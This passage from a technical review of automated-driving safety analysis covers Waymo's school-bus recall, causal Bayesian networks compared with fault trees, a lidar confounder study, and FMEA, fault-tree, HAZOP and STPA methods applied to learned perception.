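Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in December 2025 that the updates had improved performance around stopped school buses "to a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). The company also says that the recalled behaviour caused no collisions and that its cars have far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers do, although that comparison covers all driving, not just encounters with school buses.

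Austin's records make the claim plausible. By mid-January the district had issued more than 7,000 citations to all drivers, and about 1 in 290 of them (24) went to Waymo. If Waymo cars made up more than 1 in 290 of the vehicles that encountered a stopped bus, they broke the rule less often than the average driver, but nobody has published that share. In the NTSB's account of the East Oltorf Street incident, the Waymo car stopped before passing the bus, while five human drivers passed it, apparently without stopping first.

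The district's police replied that about 98 per cent of drivers who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second, while Waymo received two dozen citations. This comparison is unfair to Waymo, because one driver meets far fewer school buses than a whole fleet does. Most drivers get no citation in a semester, so most of those who got one might not get another even if they learned nothing from the first.

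Still, NHTSA is asking about the defect, which engineers should remove even if the fleet already does better than human drivers. Waymo seems to have accepted this in 2025, when its safety board looked at how often human drivers pass stopped school buses and decided on a recall anyway.

### Driving during school hours

Austin ISD asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep operating when there is proof that its software is breaking traffic rules. He notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

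Waymo has restricted its service for other defects. In 2026, it tightened weather limits because its cars could drive into standing water, and it worked on a software remedy in the meantime, according to NHTSA. It also restricted freeway driving after finding that its cars could enter closed construction zones, according to a separate NHTSA recall notice. These restrictions narrow the ODD but do not fix the defects.

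The same approach in Austin would have reduced Waymo's service by about eight hours each school day, including both rush hours, but it would have prevented nearly all the violations, whether they came from the rule about priority vehicles, the car's perception or the agent's answer. It would also have been easy to verify, because the cars' location records would show within a day whether any had driven during those hours.

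## Causal Bayesian networks compared with fault trees

Most remedies act on only one cause, whereas a ban on driving during school hours acts on several. To choose between single-cause remedies, engineers have to predict how changing each cause alone would affect the failure rate. A fault tree supports these predictions if its basic events are independent, but the conditions that trigger perception errors are often not independent.

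Gansch and colleagues propose keeping the causal analysis but replacing the fault tree with a causal Bayesian network, a graph whose arrows run from cause to effect, with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. One variable can affect several others, so traffic density, for example, can make both of a car's sensors worse at once. The calculations are based on a theory of causation developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

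### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question, each requiring more knowledge than the one below it. At the level of association, an engineer asks how often a camera system misses objects that happen to be brightly lit. The engineer can estimate this probability, P(miss | luminance = high), from recorded drives alone. Luminance is the intensity of the light from the object. At the level of intervention, the engineer asks how often the system would miss objects if someone set their luminance to high, which Pearl writes as P(miss | do(luminance = high)). At the counterfactual level, the engineer asks about a case that has already happened, such as whether the system would have detected a man in medium light after it missed him in bright light.

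Association is symmetric, so if misses are more common in poor light, poor light is also more common among the misses. These figures alone do not show which causes the other. An intervention does, because adding a street lamp can change the miss rate, while changing the detector's output does not change the street lighting.

An association between two variables can also be stronger or weaker than the effect of one on the other, or even point the opposite way, because of a confounder, which is a variable that influences both. Medical researchers deal with confounders by assigning treatments at random, but *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) points out that this is seldom possible on public roads. (Tjark Koopmann is a different person from Philip Koopman.) Researchers may not create black ice on a street to measure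 its effect, and results from a test track carry over to public roads only if the causes work the same way in both places. With Pearl's method, engineers can often calculate the effect of an intervention from ordinary recordings if they have the right graph.

### Weather and luminance

Gansch and colleagues show the difference with an invented example. Weather affects how brightly objects are lit, and both affect how often a camera system misses them. The table shows how the weather differs between brightly and moderately lit objects.

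| Weather | Share of all objects | Share of medium-luminance objects | Share of high-luminance objects | Missed at medium luminance | Missed at high luminance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 60% | 53.3% | 82.5% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Rain | 30% | 40.0% | 15.0% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| Snow | 10% | 6.7% | 2.5% | 9.0% | 10.5% |

In every kind of weather, the system misses more objects at high luminance than at medium. But most brightly lit objects appear in sunshine, where the system does well anyway. The observed miss rate weights each kind of weather by its share at that luminance:

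high: 0.825 × 4.0 + 0.15 × 8.0 + 0.025 × 10.5 = 4.76 per cent

medium: 0.533 × 3.5 + 0.4 × 7.0 + 0.067 × 9.0 = 5.27 per cent.

High luminance therefore looks better. To calculate the effect of an intervention, the engineer deletes the arrow from weather to luminance, because someone is now setting the luminance and the weather no longer influences it. The weather itself stays as it was, so each kind gets its share of all objects:

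P(miss | do(L = l)) = Σ P(miss | L = l, W = w) × P(W = w),

where L is luminance, W is weather and the sum runs over the three kinds of weather. For high luminance this gives 0.6 × 4.0 + 0.3 × 8.0 + 0.1 × 10.5 = 5.85 per cent. The same calculation for the other levels gives these results:

| Luminance | Observed miss rate | Miss rate under intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.20% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.27% | 5.10% |
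| High | 4.76% | 5.85% |

High luminance has the lowest observed miss rate but the highest miss rate under intervention. Low luminance looks very harmful in the recordings mainly because it is common in snow.

Suppose that engineers add software that corrects the brightness of each image before the detection network receives it. If they trust the observed rates, they will make images brighter. Gansch and colleagues calculate that turning a tenth of the dark images into medium ones and half of the medium images into bright ones raises the overall miss rate from 5.5 to 5.66 per cent. A correction based on the intervention figures shifts a tenth of the dark images and two fifths of the bright ones to medium, and lowers the rate to 5.39 per cent. Per 100,000 objects, the first correction causes about 155 more misses and the second prevents about 110.

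This calculation assumes that a software correction has the same effect as a real change in the light, which is doubtful because brightening a dark image also amplifies its noise. Engineers wouldn't need the calculation here anyway. They could easily perform the intervention itself by running the same recorded images through the detector with and without the correction and counting the misses. Pearl's method is more useful for conditions that engineers cannot set, such as weather and traffic.

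Its results also depend on how finely the engineers divide the confounder. If they had recorded the weather only as sunny or bad, with rain and snow combined, the same formula would give 6.10 per cent for low luminance, 5.01 for medium and 5.74 for high. Low luminance would again look worse than high, because "bad weather" includes much more snow when it is dark.

Even the complete tables are not enough to determine the counterfactual, whether an object missed in one light would have been detected in another. In sunshine, the system misses 4 per cent of objects at high luminance and 3.5 per cent at medium luminance. Changing from high to medium luminance could let it detect anywhere from an eighth of the objects it had missed, if the change causes no new misses, to all of them, if the two groups of missed objects do not overlap. An investigator who wants to know whether better exposure would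 have saved a particular pedestrian needs to rerun that scene.

### Two sensors in a tree and in a network

The second example is the earlier system with two sensors and a fusion step. Sensor 1 has trouble with small and hidden objects, and sensor 2 with dense traffic and distant objects. The fault tree treats these four triggering conditions as independent events, each either present or absent. The Bayesian network adds arrows from traffic density and object size to occlusion. It also allows intermediate states, so it can separate partly hidden objects (about 45 per cent) from largely hidden ones (another 10 per cent), which a yes-or-no event cannot do.

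The network's gates are also less strict than a fault tree's. If both sensors miss an object, the fused result misses it in 95 per cent of cases. If only one sensor misses it, the fused result does so in 1 case in 10,000. Gansch and colleagues allow for these exceptions because the graph describes objects in a picture, not the bits and pixels that would determine the outcome exactly.

They then calculate the two importance measures familiar from fault trees. Birnbaum importance appears here as additional misses per 10,000 objects.

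| Triggering condition | Birnbaum importance, tree | Birnbaum importance, network | Risk reduction worth, tree | Risk reduction worth, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small object | 3.78 | 3.12 | 2.8 | 1.50 |
| Largely hidden object | 3.36 | 4.39 | 1.4 | 1.33 |
| Dense traffic | 2.94 | 3.35 | Infinite | 3.59 |
| Distant object | 3.92 | 3.52 | Infinite | 2.31 |

The infinite risk reduction worth of dense traffic means that the tree predicts no misses when traffic is not dense. A designer who believed this could restrict the vehicle to quieter roads and claim perfect perception there. In the network, the system misses about 1.9 in 10,000 objects overall and still misses about 0.5 in 10,000 when traffic is not dense, because sensor 2 sometimes fails in good conditions too. The infinite value arises because the tree omits these failures, not because it assumes independence. An analyst could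 repair the tree by adding an event for them.

The change in occlusion's Birnbaum importance has more to do with dependence. Occlusion ranks third in the tree and first in the network, but part of the network's 4.39 is the effect of traffic, because dense traffic makes hidden objects more common and also impairs sensor 2. Intervening to make an object largely hidden adds only about 2.2 misses per 10,000, calculated from the published tables. The other three conditions have no causes in the graph, so their values stay the same under intervention, and occlusion drops from first place to last. Applying the old formula to the new graph would therefore mislead an engineer more than the tree would in this case.

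In a tree with independent basic events, observing a condition and setting it give the same answer, so analysts never had to distinguish between them. For networks, Gansch and colleagues define causal versions of the measures. The relative causal effect is

RCE = P(Y | do(X = x)) / P(Y | do(X = x_ref)),

where Y is a missed object and x_ref is the normal state of condition X. Dense traffic has a relative causal effect of 9.64 compared with light traffic, and a largely hidden object 3.95 compared with a fully visible one. Like Birnbaum importance, this ratio ignores how common the condition is. The interventional risk reduction worth takes that into account by dividing the present miss rate by the rate after an intervention that removes the condition. For largely hidden objects it is 1.20, while the ordinary measure is 1.33. Engineers who found a way to prevent heavy occlusion would thus eliminate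 a sixth of all misses, not the quarter that the observed figures suggest.

Setting two conditions at once in a causal Bayesian network serves the same purpose as cut sets in a fault tree. The worst pair is dense traffic with a largely hidden object, which multiplies the miss rate by 32 compared with light traffic and full visibility. Pairs that impair both sensors tend to be the most harmful, since the system rarely misses an object that one sensor has detected. However, dense traffic with a distant object raises the rate 23-fold, and both of those conditions act mainly on sensor 2.

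### Effects along separate paths

Traffic density affects the fused result along two paths, because dense traffic hides objects from sensor 1 and directly impairs sensor 2. A path-specific effect measures the influence along one path alone, by treating traffic as dense for that path and light for the other. This calculation is counterfactual because no real street can be both dense and light at once, but the graph and ordinary data are sometimes enough to carry it out.

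Changing light traffic to dense traffic adds about 3.5 misses per 10,000 objects. The path through sensor 2 alone adds 2.86 (82 per cent), and the path through occlusion alone adds 0.08 (2 per cent). The remaining 15 per cent or so occurs only when traffic impairs both sensors, so it cannot be assigned to either path alone, as with dusk and the half-hidden pedestrian. Making sensor 2 as good in dense traffic as in light traffic would remove about 98 per cent of the effect, while shielding sensor 1 from the additional occlusion would remove about 18 per cent. These percentages add up to more than 100 because either remedy would also remove the misses that occur only when both sensors are impaired.

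Designers can use this breakdown, which a fault tree cannot provide, to decide which sensor to work on. In this example, however, the dependence has little effect on the overall miss rate. The tables imply that both sensors miss the same object only about 6 per cent more often than they would if their errors were independent. The increase was much larger in earlier examples with a few very hard scenes. Separate fault trees for each level of traffic would also give the right total here, because only traffic links the two sensors' errors, but the network does the calculation in one graph.

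### Criticality and safety principles

Koopmann and colleagues apply the theory to traffic, before anyone has chosen particular sensors. They build on the criticality analysis of Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (*Criticality Analysis for the Verification and Validation of Automated Vehicles*), which reduces the variety of traffic situations to a manageable list of dangerous influences. Criticality is roughly the combined risk to everyone in a traffic situation. A criticality phenomenon is a factor associated with higher criticality, such as a coefficient of friction between tyre and road of 0.4 or less. One possible measure of criticality is the Brake Threat Number, which is the deceleration the car needs divided by the deceleration available to it.

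For each phenomenon, the analyst draws a graph of its causes and effects, then asks whether the graph explains how the phenomenon arises, how large the phenomenon's effect on criticality is, how much of the measured criticality it explains, and how much a proposed safety principle would reduce criticality. One such principle is that the car must not drive when at least 10 millimetres of rain an hour falls in freezing temperatures.

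The analysts would reject a rule such as "always stay five metres away from other road users" as a remedy for slippery roads. The rule lowers average criticality, but it does not help a car that skids on an empty road, and it keeps cars needlessly far from parked vehicles. The same objection applies to any remedy supported only by an improved average.

In an invented example, braking distances are long in 60 per cent of cases if heavy rain is imposed and in 40 per cent if it is prevented. The average causal effect is therefore 20 percentage points, and the relative effect is 1.5. Because it does not always rain heavily, preventing heavy rain would eliminate only 14 per cent of all long braking distances. Two graphs can give exactly the same frequency of heavy rain but different causes for it. A model can therefore match the observed frequency and still lead to wrong conclusions about prevention.

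Analysts can estimate the effect of X on Y from recordings without measuring every variable in the graph, as long as they measure a set that satisfies Pearl's back-door criterion. No variable in the set may be an effect of X, and together the variables must block every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. In the brightness example, weather alone is enough. Analysts also have to avoid adjusting for a common effect of two causes, because that creates an association where none existed. For instance, if a car saves recordings only after hard braking, slippery roads and sudden obstacles will seem related in those recordings even if they are independent across all driving.

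For slippery roads, the graph has about 40 variables, and a program found a sufficient set of nine, including tyre pressure, tyre temperature, speed and planned steering. A car can measure or infer all nine. But even with only two levels per variable, there are 512 combinations, and estimating the effect requires enough data on both slippery and normal roads for each combination that matters. The 2022 version left this estimation to future work. The peer-reviewed version, *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Koopmann, Putze and colleagues, 2025), uses the effect of low friction on the Brake Threat Number as its main example.

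The friction graph also excludes any other vehicle that affects the car's behaviour. Two drivers who react to each other would create a loop of arrows, which these graphs do not allow. This is a serious restriction for a method meant to analyse traffic. Using separate variables for successive moments can remove the loop, but it makes the graph much larger.

### A confounder found in lidar data

*Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023), a doctoral thesis written with Bosch, reports the most substantial test on real sensor data. A test car carried four lidars on its roof, and a neural network detected other cars in their data. Two lidar experts and two safety researchers helped collect the expert knowledge used to build the graph. In the graph, occlusion, reflections and truncation (an object lying partly outside the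 field of view) cause the detector to miss cars, and weather acts through the road surface and the light. Almost all the data came from motorways, with 199,645 data points compared with 863 from towns. Elsewhere, however, the thesis gives the size of the dataset as roughly 20,000.

Adee wanted to find triggering conditions that the experts had overlooked. A program learned the probability tables from 80 per cent of the data, then searched the rest for scenes where improbable observations were more common than chance would explain. The experts examined each flagged scene and either called it a coincidence or suggested what was missing from the graph. They found a possible missing condition in just over half of the roughly 60 scenes flagged for missed cars, and named traffic density in 20 scenes. In the thesis, Adee then tested several changes to the graph by checking whether they reduced the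 number of flagged scenes.

| Change to the graph | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density causes misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density causes occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density causes reflections | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Vehicle activity (such as parked or moving) causes misses | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Road type causes misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
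| Truncation removed as a cause of misses | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

The graph therefore included traffic density as a confounder of occlusion and misses, and Adee recalculated the effect of occlusion. In one area, 40 to 60 metres from the car along its length and 30 to 40 metres to its side, the detector missed 79 per cent of largely hidden cars. The calculated miss rate under intervention was 95 per cent. If the limit were 80 per cent, the detector would pass on the observed rate but fail on the causal one.

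This shows that the distinction can matter in real data, but not that 95 per cent is correct. Nobody tested that figure by hiding cars at random. Chance could explain part of the difference, because the grid has 140 such areas and one far to the side may contain few largely hidden cars at each level of traffic. The result also depends on the experts' arrow from traffic to occlusion. If the arrow ran the other way, the tables would fit the data equally well, but traffic would no longer be a confounder and the correct figure would be 79 per cent. The experts' direction is surely right here, since more traffic hides more cars. For less obvious pairs of variables, the number of flagged scenes could not show which way the arrow should run.

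Adee acknowledges related weaknesses. Traffic density may affect misses through a third variable missing from the graph, and collecting training and test data at the same places and times can make the estimates look more accurate than they are. Gansch supervised the thesis at Bosch, and both co-authored the work on criticality, so these studies are not independent confirmation.

### Other evidence from real data

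Other work uses similar graphs or real recordings but doesn't validate predicted interventions on perception. *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Dai, 2025) converts fault trees into Bayesian networks and identifies adverse weather and occlusion as the main contributors to failed object detection, with posterior probabilities of 45.76 and 58.72 per cent respectively. These probabilities measure how likely each condition is once a failure has occurred, which is an association. If 55 per cent of all objects were occluded to some degree, occlusion in 58.72 per cent of failures would suggest only a small effect.

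Data can be scarce for commercial reasons too. Fraunhofer's *Explainable Statistical Evaluation of an Automated Driving System Functionality* (2024) presents a network by the safety consultancy exida for vehicles cutting in on a motorway. Exida had to base the network's distributions on experience because car makers had not released their fleet data for publication. In the simulations, the automated driving system missed the risk target over the full range of conditions but met it when the most dangerous factors stayed within limits. This result supports monitoring those factors, if the assumed distributions are realistic.

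Real recordings of traffic are easier to obtain. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) tested software that recognises criticality phenomena on drone recordings of more than 11,500 road users at four intersections in Aachen, but did not estimate the effects of those phenomena. *teLLMe Why (Ain't Nothing but a Jam)* (2026) estimates effects from urban driving video, such as the effect of rain on traffic at intersections. It reports the graph and its assumptions alongside each estimate, but it analyses traffic rather than the errors of an ADS.

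For a convincing validation, engineers would use road data to predict the effect of an intervention and then carry out the intervention. For example, they could predict how many fewer cars a lidar system would miss if it were mounted higher, which reduces occlusion, and then raise the sensors on half the fleet. Gansch and colleagues name validation on real data as the next step.

### The trained model as a single node

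Gansch and colleagues prefer to let experts draw the graph and to learn the probabilities from data, because people judge probabilities poorly. This leaves the most consequential judgments to the experts. Omitting an arrow rules out an effect, whereas the data may still show that an included arrow has no effect. Omitting a common cause can bias every estimate that depends on it. If dirty lenses are more common in snow but also cause missed detections in other weather, a graph without them will overstate the effect of snow. Fault trees have the same weakness, but it is easier to see because multiplying two probabilities in a tree is clearly an assumption, not a result learned from road data.

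All these graphs represent the trained model only by its inputs and outputs. The tables for a sensor show how often it misses objects of a given size at a given level of occlusion, but not why. The graphs don't include the training images, labels or loss function. Analysts could add these as variables, but they would have to train many networks to fill in the tables.

The do-operator also relies on the fifth assumption of fault analysis, because the operator replaces the mechanism behind one variable and leaves all the others unchanged. Restricting an automated car to light traffic may come close to this, but retraining does not, because it can change every miss rate in the table. The part of the graph that describes the road still holds after retraining, since a new network does not change how often traffic hides another car. Engineers can re-estimate the miss rates by running the new network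 on the same labelled recordings, so the graph may not need to change when the tables are updated for each release.

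## Extending hazard analysis to training data and system behaviour

Causal graphs leave out the training data and include little about the rules that determine how the car responds to a detection. Safety engineers have extended older forms of hazard analysis to cover both. Some apply failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to the process that produces the network instead of to the network. Others add functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions to the fault tree. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), engineers start from a diagram of who or what controls the car and look for commands that would be dangerous in some situation.

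The case of the man who stepped out from behind a parked car at dusk is a suitable test for all these methods. The tracking software required detections in two consecutive images, but the network detected him in two of six images that were not consecutive. Information about him therefore reached the planner too late, even though no component had malfunctioned.

### FMEA of the training process

An FMEA that treats a trained network as a component can list few failures except "wrong output". Manufacturers also use a variant called process FMEA, which lists the ways a production step can go wrong. In *The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues treat machine learning as such a process. Most of them work for Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks. They divide the process into eleven steps and list several failures and controls for each. The table gives one example per step.

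| Step | Possible failure | Suggested control |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data requests | The request omits data the model needs | Define the problem clearly |
| Collect data | The data contain too few rare situations | Sample diverse scenes, including edge cases |
| Ingest data | Recordings from different sensors are out of step | Time-stamp and synchronise them |
| Validate data | Dirt on a sensor distorts the data | Compare readings with a stored baseline |
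| Preprocess data | Poor handling of missing values biases the model | Standardise data cleaning |
| Train model | The model fits its training data too closely | Cross-validate on different subsets |
| Tune model | The tuned model does not generalise | Evaluate it on separate data |
| Analyse model | The team relies on a single metric | Use several metrics |
| Deploy model | Nobody can undo a bad release | Provide a software rollback |
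| Validate model | The test set derives from the training data | Collect an independent test set |
| Analyse feedback | Performance drifts unnoticed | Monitor for drift |

Their template already contains the failure modes, causes and controls. Guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" link each failure mode to its causes. The team adds the effect on the vehicle, the ratings, the recommended action and the person responsible for it. For the man at dusk, one row might look like this, with invented ratings from 1 to 10:

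| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Step | Collect data |
| Failure mode | Insufficient training data (guide word "too little") |
| Cause | The recordings contain few half-hidden pedestrians at dusk |
| Effect | The planner learns of a pedestrian too late to stop |
| Current control | Diverse sampling |
| Severity, occurrence, detection | 10, 6, 7 |
| Risk priority number | 10 × 6 × 7 = 420 |
| Action | Record more such scenes, and report their miss rate separately |

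A high detection rating means that the team is unlikely to notice the problem in time. If the action lowers occurrence to 3 and detection to 2, the risk priority number falls to 60. This number is not a probability, so the team cannot enter it in a fault tree. The ratings are ranks, so a failure rated 6 for occurrence does not necessarily happen twice as often as one rated 3. Multiplying the ratings can also put problems in the wrong order. A failure rated 10 for severity and 2 for both occurrence and detection scores 40, while one rated 4 for severity and 5 for the other two scores 100, even though only the first may be able to kill someone.

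The method is useful because it can find mistakes before there is a model to test. For example, if the dusk images in the test set came from the same drives as those in the training set, the network could score well on them and still do badly on other streets. An analyst who examines only the finished car would have no reason to ask where the test images came from.

The method helps less with the tracking rule, which programmers wrote and which is not part of training. The template covers it only through a general entry for problems that arise when developers integrate the model. The row above also rests on the assumption that a lack of dusk images caused the low scores, and engineers would still have to retrain several networks to test it. Some of the suggested controls do not match their failures. For inadequate feature engineering (a poor choice of the quantities the model learns from),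 the template's control is to document all transformations of the data. These records help engineers find the mistake afterwards but do not prevent it. Schmitt and colleagues suggest using the template as a checklist, but a team that did so could tick this item without reducing the risk.

A pre-filled template makes the analysis depend less on the team's imagination, at least for mistakes that machine-learning engineers already know. But the template doesn't include parked cars or dusk, so the team has to think of those. There is no evidence yet that the method finds hazards early, and Schmitt and colleagues leave even a proof of concept to future work.

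A project on driverless regional trains in Germany tried a similar list. The project, described in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025), assigned known safety concerns about AI to the phases of development and looked for evidence that developers had dealt with each one. Existing methods were enough for many concerns, such as inaccurate labels and overfitting. The project could not show that it had dealt with "unreliability in corner cases", because that requires a way to find the corner cases within the ODD. The man at dusk is such a case, so the list would have included the type of problem but not helped anyone find him. Zeller and Schnitzer say that such lists are not meant to be complete, and recommend adding to them for each use.

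### Component fault and deficiency trees

A component fault tree gives each component its own small fault tree, with inputs for failures from other components and outputs for failures it passes on. Engineers connect these trees the way the components are connected, and can reuse them in other products. In *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, Zeller adds what he calls deficiencies to form a component fault and deficiency tree. A deficiency is a functional insufficiency together with the condition that triggers it.

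A patent on the method, *Computer-implemented method for generating a component fault and deficiency tree* (2024), gives the basic form. An OR gate joins the component's failures and deficiencies, and an AND gate joins the result to a mitigation. For the detector, this could be

T = (F OR D) AND M,

where T is a late report of a pedestrian, F is a frozen camera image, and D is a low score for a half-hidden person at dusk. M has to mean that the mitigation fails, for example because a program that checks the network's outputs while the car is driving notices nothing wrong. The minimal cut sets are {F, M} and {D, M}. If the design has no mitigation, M is always true and D alone is enough to cause the late report. An analyst can therefore go through the cut sets and see which weaknesses nobody has covered.

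Zeller, who works at Siemens, tried the method on a small rover that brakes by itself. It measures distances with ultrasonic sensors, detects pedestrians in camera images with a neural network called YOLO, and combines the two. He analysed two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop, by drawing a tree for each component, working back from the actuators to the sensors. He reports that the cut sets showed where mitigations were missing, and that different experts could work on different parts of the tree. He concludes only that the method is feasible, not that it finds hazards other methods miss.

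Such a tree can show combinations of broken hardware and a weak network. On the rover, a defective ultrasonic sensor might do little harm until the camera network also fails to recognise a half-hidden person. An FMEA of the training process would not include the ultrasonic sensor. But as with any fault tree, the analyst can only add deficiencies they already know about.

The patent says that engineers can assign probabilities to deficiencies and use the standard fault tree calculations. Zeller, however, says that no approach for quantifying deficiencies is available yet, and suggests Bayesian networks. The calculation is easy, but its input, the probability of D, depends both on how often half-hidden people step into the road at dusk and on how often the network then gives them a low score. The first frequency can change when the car moves to another city, and the second when engineers retrain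 the network. Modelling D as a single event hides this difference, and Zeller acknowledges that it is sometimes better to show the weakness and the triggering condition separately.

### Fault trees with environmental conditions

Kramer, Neurohr and colleagues had separated the two in a method they published in 2020. They begin with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a keyword technique that the chemical industry developed in the 1970s. Analysts apply words such as "no", "too late" and "too many" to each manoeuvre of the car, and then to the input, computation and output of each functional unit. Applying "too late" to the detector's output gives the late report of the pedestrian. The analysts then record its effect on the car, its possible causes in the system and the environmental conditions that could trigger it.

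In the fault tree that follows, a weakness can lead to a failure further up only under certain environmental conditions. In the example of the man at dusk, the weakness is the network's low scores, and the conditions are poor light and a parked car in front of him.

Kramer and colleagues applied the method to a concept for an ADS that drives on German motorways at up to 130 km/h. In one scenario they found, fog impairs the lidar, and the car then enters a tunnel where poor lighting impairs the cameras. A much slower car cuts in from the left, outside the front radar's field of view, so all three types of sensor are limited at once. An FMEA of the training process would be unlikely to reveal this combination, because it depends on the traffic and on where the radar points.

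The method also estimates the probability of a hazard. Analysts give each condition an exposure, which is how common the condition is, and an error rate, which is the probability that the error spreads up the tree when the condition is present. If a hazard requires several conditions, they multiply the exposures and error rates of all of them. Kramer and colleagues call the result an upper bound, but it may not be one if the conditions tend to occur together.

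The earlier invented figures show the problem. Suppose a tenth of all pedestrians appear at dusk, and 30 per cent of those are half hidden, compared with 10 per cent by day. The system misses 20 per cent of half-hidden pedestrians at dusk, so these misses affect 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.006 of all pedestrians, or 6 in 1,000. The table compares this rate with the method's results, given that 12 per cent of all pedestrians are half hidden.

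| Calculation | Misses of half-hidden pedestrians at dusk, per 1,000 pedestrians |
|---|---|
| True rate | 6 |
| Method, with both error rates set to 1 | 0.1 × 0.12 = 12 |
| Method, with the measured miss rates for dusk (8.1%) and for half-hidden people (7.25%) | 0.1 × 0.081 × 0.12 × 0.0725 = 0.07 |

Kramer and colleagues recommend using an error rate of 1 where the true rate is unknown, and the bound holds in this example if engineers do so. If they replace the 1s with measured rates, the "upper bound" drops to about 1/85 of the true value. They can avoid this by treating "half hidden at dusk" as one condition with its own exposure and error rate, or by representing the dependence in a causal graph, as Koopmann and colleagues later did for slippery roads.

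The calculation also works in reverse, to find the highest acceptable error rate. Suppose a regulator allowed this kind of miss at most once in 100,000 hours of driving, and a car meets a half-hidden person stepping out at dusk once in 1,000 hours. The system could then miss at most 1 such person in 100, so a miss rate of 20 per cent would be 20 times too high.

The man was detected late only because of a particular sequence of scores, so limiting errors in single images would not be enough. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes a fault tree whose events are patterns over time, and sets limits on how often a dangerous pattern may occur. With a miss rate of 10 per cent, six successive images contain no two detections in a row in about 4 of 1,000 encounters if misses are independent, but in 100 of 1,000 if a miss persists through all six images.

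The keywords prompt analysts to consider every function, but analysts still need to know that fog affects a lidar and that the radar does not cover the sides. They also rate how likely a human driver is to cope with each condition, and if a human would probably struggle too, they may argue that they have not found a new cause of risk. They could dismiss the half-hidden man at dusk for this reason, because a human driver would also find him hard to see, even though a human might have slowed down before he appeared.

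Kramer and colleagues say that the method was usable in practice, and that only later evidence, such as hazard rates in real traffic, can show how well it finds hazards compared with STPA. A similar study, *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), examined a planner that chooses its path by mathematical optimisation rather than with a trained model, and used the results to improve the planner's architecture and refine its specification.

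### The four steps of STPA

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, attributes accidents to inadequate control, not only to failed components. Her method has become fairly common in the car industry, and the German industry association VDA (2025) covers it alongside FMEA and FTA in a volume on analysis methods. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes the method in four steps, which could be applied to the man at dusk as follows.

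1. The analysts define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is an injury to a pedestrian, and the hazard is that the car is too close to a person to stop.

2. They draw the control structure. The planner sends commands to the brakes and receives feedback from the camera through the detector and the tracking software. It also has a process model, which is its current picture of the road. The diagram can include people too, such as the engineers who set the detection threshold and receive reports from the fleet.

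3. They ask how each command could be unsafe. There are four types of unsafe control action:

| Type | Example for the brakes |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The planner does not brake for the man |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The planner brakes hard for a false alarm with a lorry close behind |
| Given at the wrong time | The planner brakes when the car can no longer stop |
| Applied for the wrong length of time | The planner releases the brakes when the tracking software loses the man |

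4. They look for loss scenarios that explain how this could happen. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), these fall into two classes. Either the controller gives an unsafe command, or something prevents a command from being carried out properly. The man at dusk belongs to the first class, because the planner's process model showed an empty road. A planner that brakes in time on a road covered with wet leaves would belong to the second.

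The analysts then turn the scenarios into requirements. For example, they could require the car to slow gently after a single detection near parked cars, and to brake hard only after two. This would reduce the danger without making the car brake hard for every false alarm. An FMEA of the training process would probably have led to more dusk images instead.

STPA is well suited to finding reasonable rules that are dangerous in combination, such as the threshold and the tracking rule in this example, which both did what their designers intended. Analysts can also use the diagram to treat a person as a controller who may misunderstand the situation, such as the remote agent who told a Waymo car that a stopped school bus had no active signals. The keywords that Kramer and colleagues use would lead analysts to many of the same unsafe commands, since some of the keywords come from STPA. But their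 model of the system covers the flow of information inside the car, so analysts could easily overlook an agent in another state.

STPA does not give probabilities, so a designer choosing a threshold cannot use it to judge whether late braking at dusk is a greater risk than hard braking for false alarms. A lower threshold would reduce the first risk but increase the second. STPA also depends on the analysts to think of the situations in which a command is unsafe. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric air taxis, addressed this through workshops in which pilots, operators, manufacturers and the British aviation regulator reviewed the findings. Such reviews can add situations that are new to the analysts, but they cannot supply those that nobody has encountered.

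### STPA for learned driving and flying

In an ordinary STPA diagram, an end-to-end driving model is a single box. Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *UniSTPA*, divide the box into modules such as perception and planning. They also add the stages of development to the diagram: information gathering, data preparation, training, verification and deployment. They applied the method to a system that drives on motorways and hands control back to the driver when it reaches its limits, and looked for unsafe control actions at each stage. One example is designing the training scenes incompletely, which biases the data. A developer who leaves parked cars out of the simulated streets would be making this mistake, so the method covers some of the same faults as an FMEA of the training process.

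The approach works for models that developers train as a whole but build from modules with explicit interfaces. Analysts would have to treat a model without such modules as a single component.

Kou and colleagues say that an analyst using traditional STPA, which looks only at the car in operation, would have missed most of the unsafe control actions they present. But they chose those examples to illustrate their own method's broader coverage, so this doesn't show how many more hazards it finds overall. They also rate five methods on nine characteristics, based on their own judgment rather than an experiment. For analysing learned systems, they rate FTA and FMEA as weak, STPA as moderate and their own method as strong. They rate the cost of both forms of STPA as high and that of FTA and FMEA as low.

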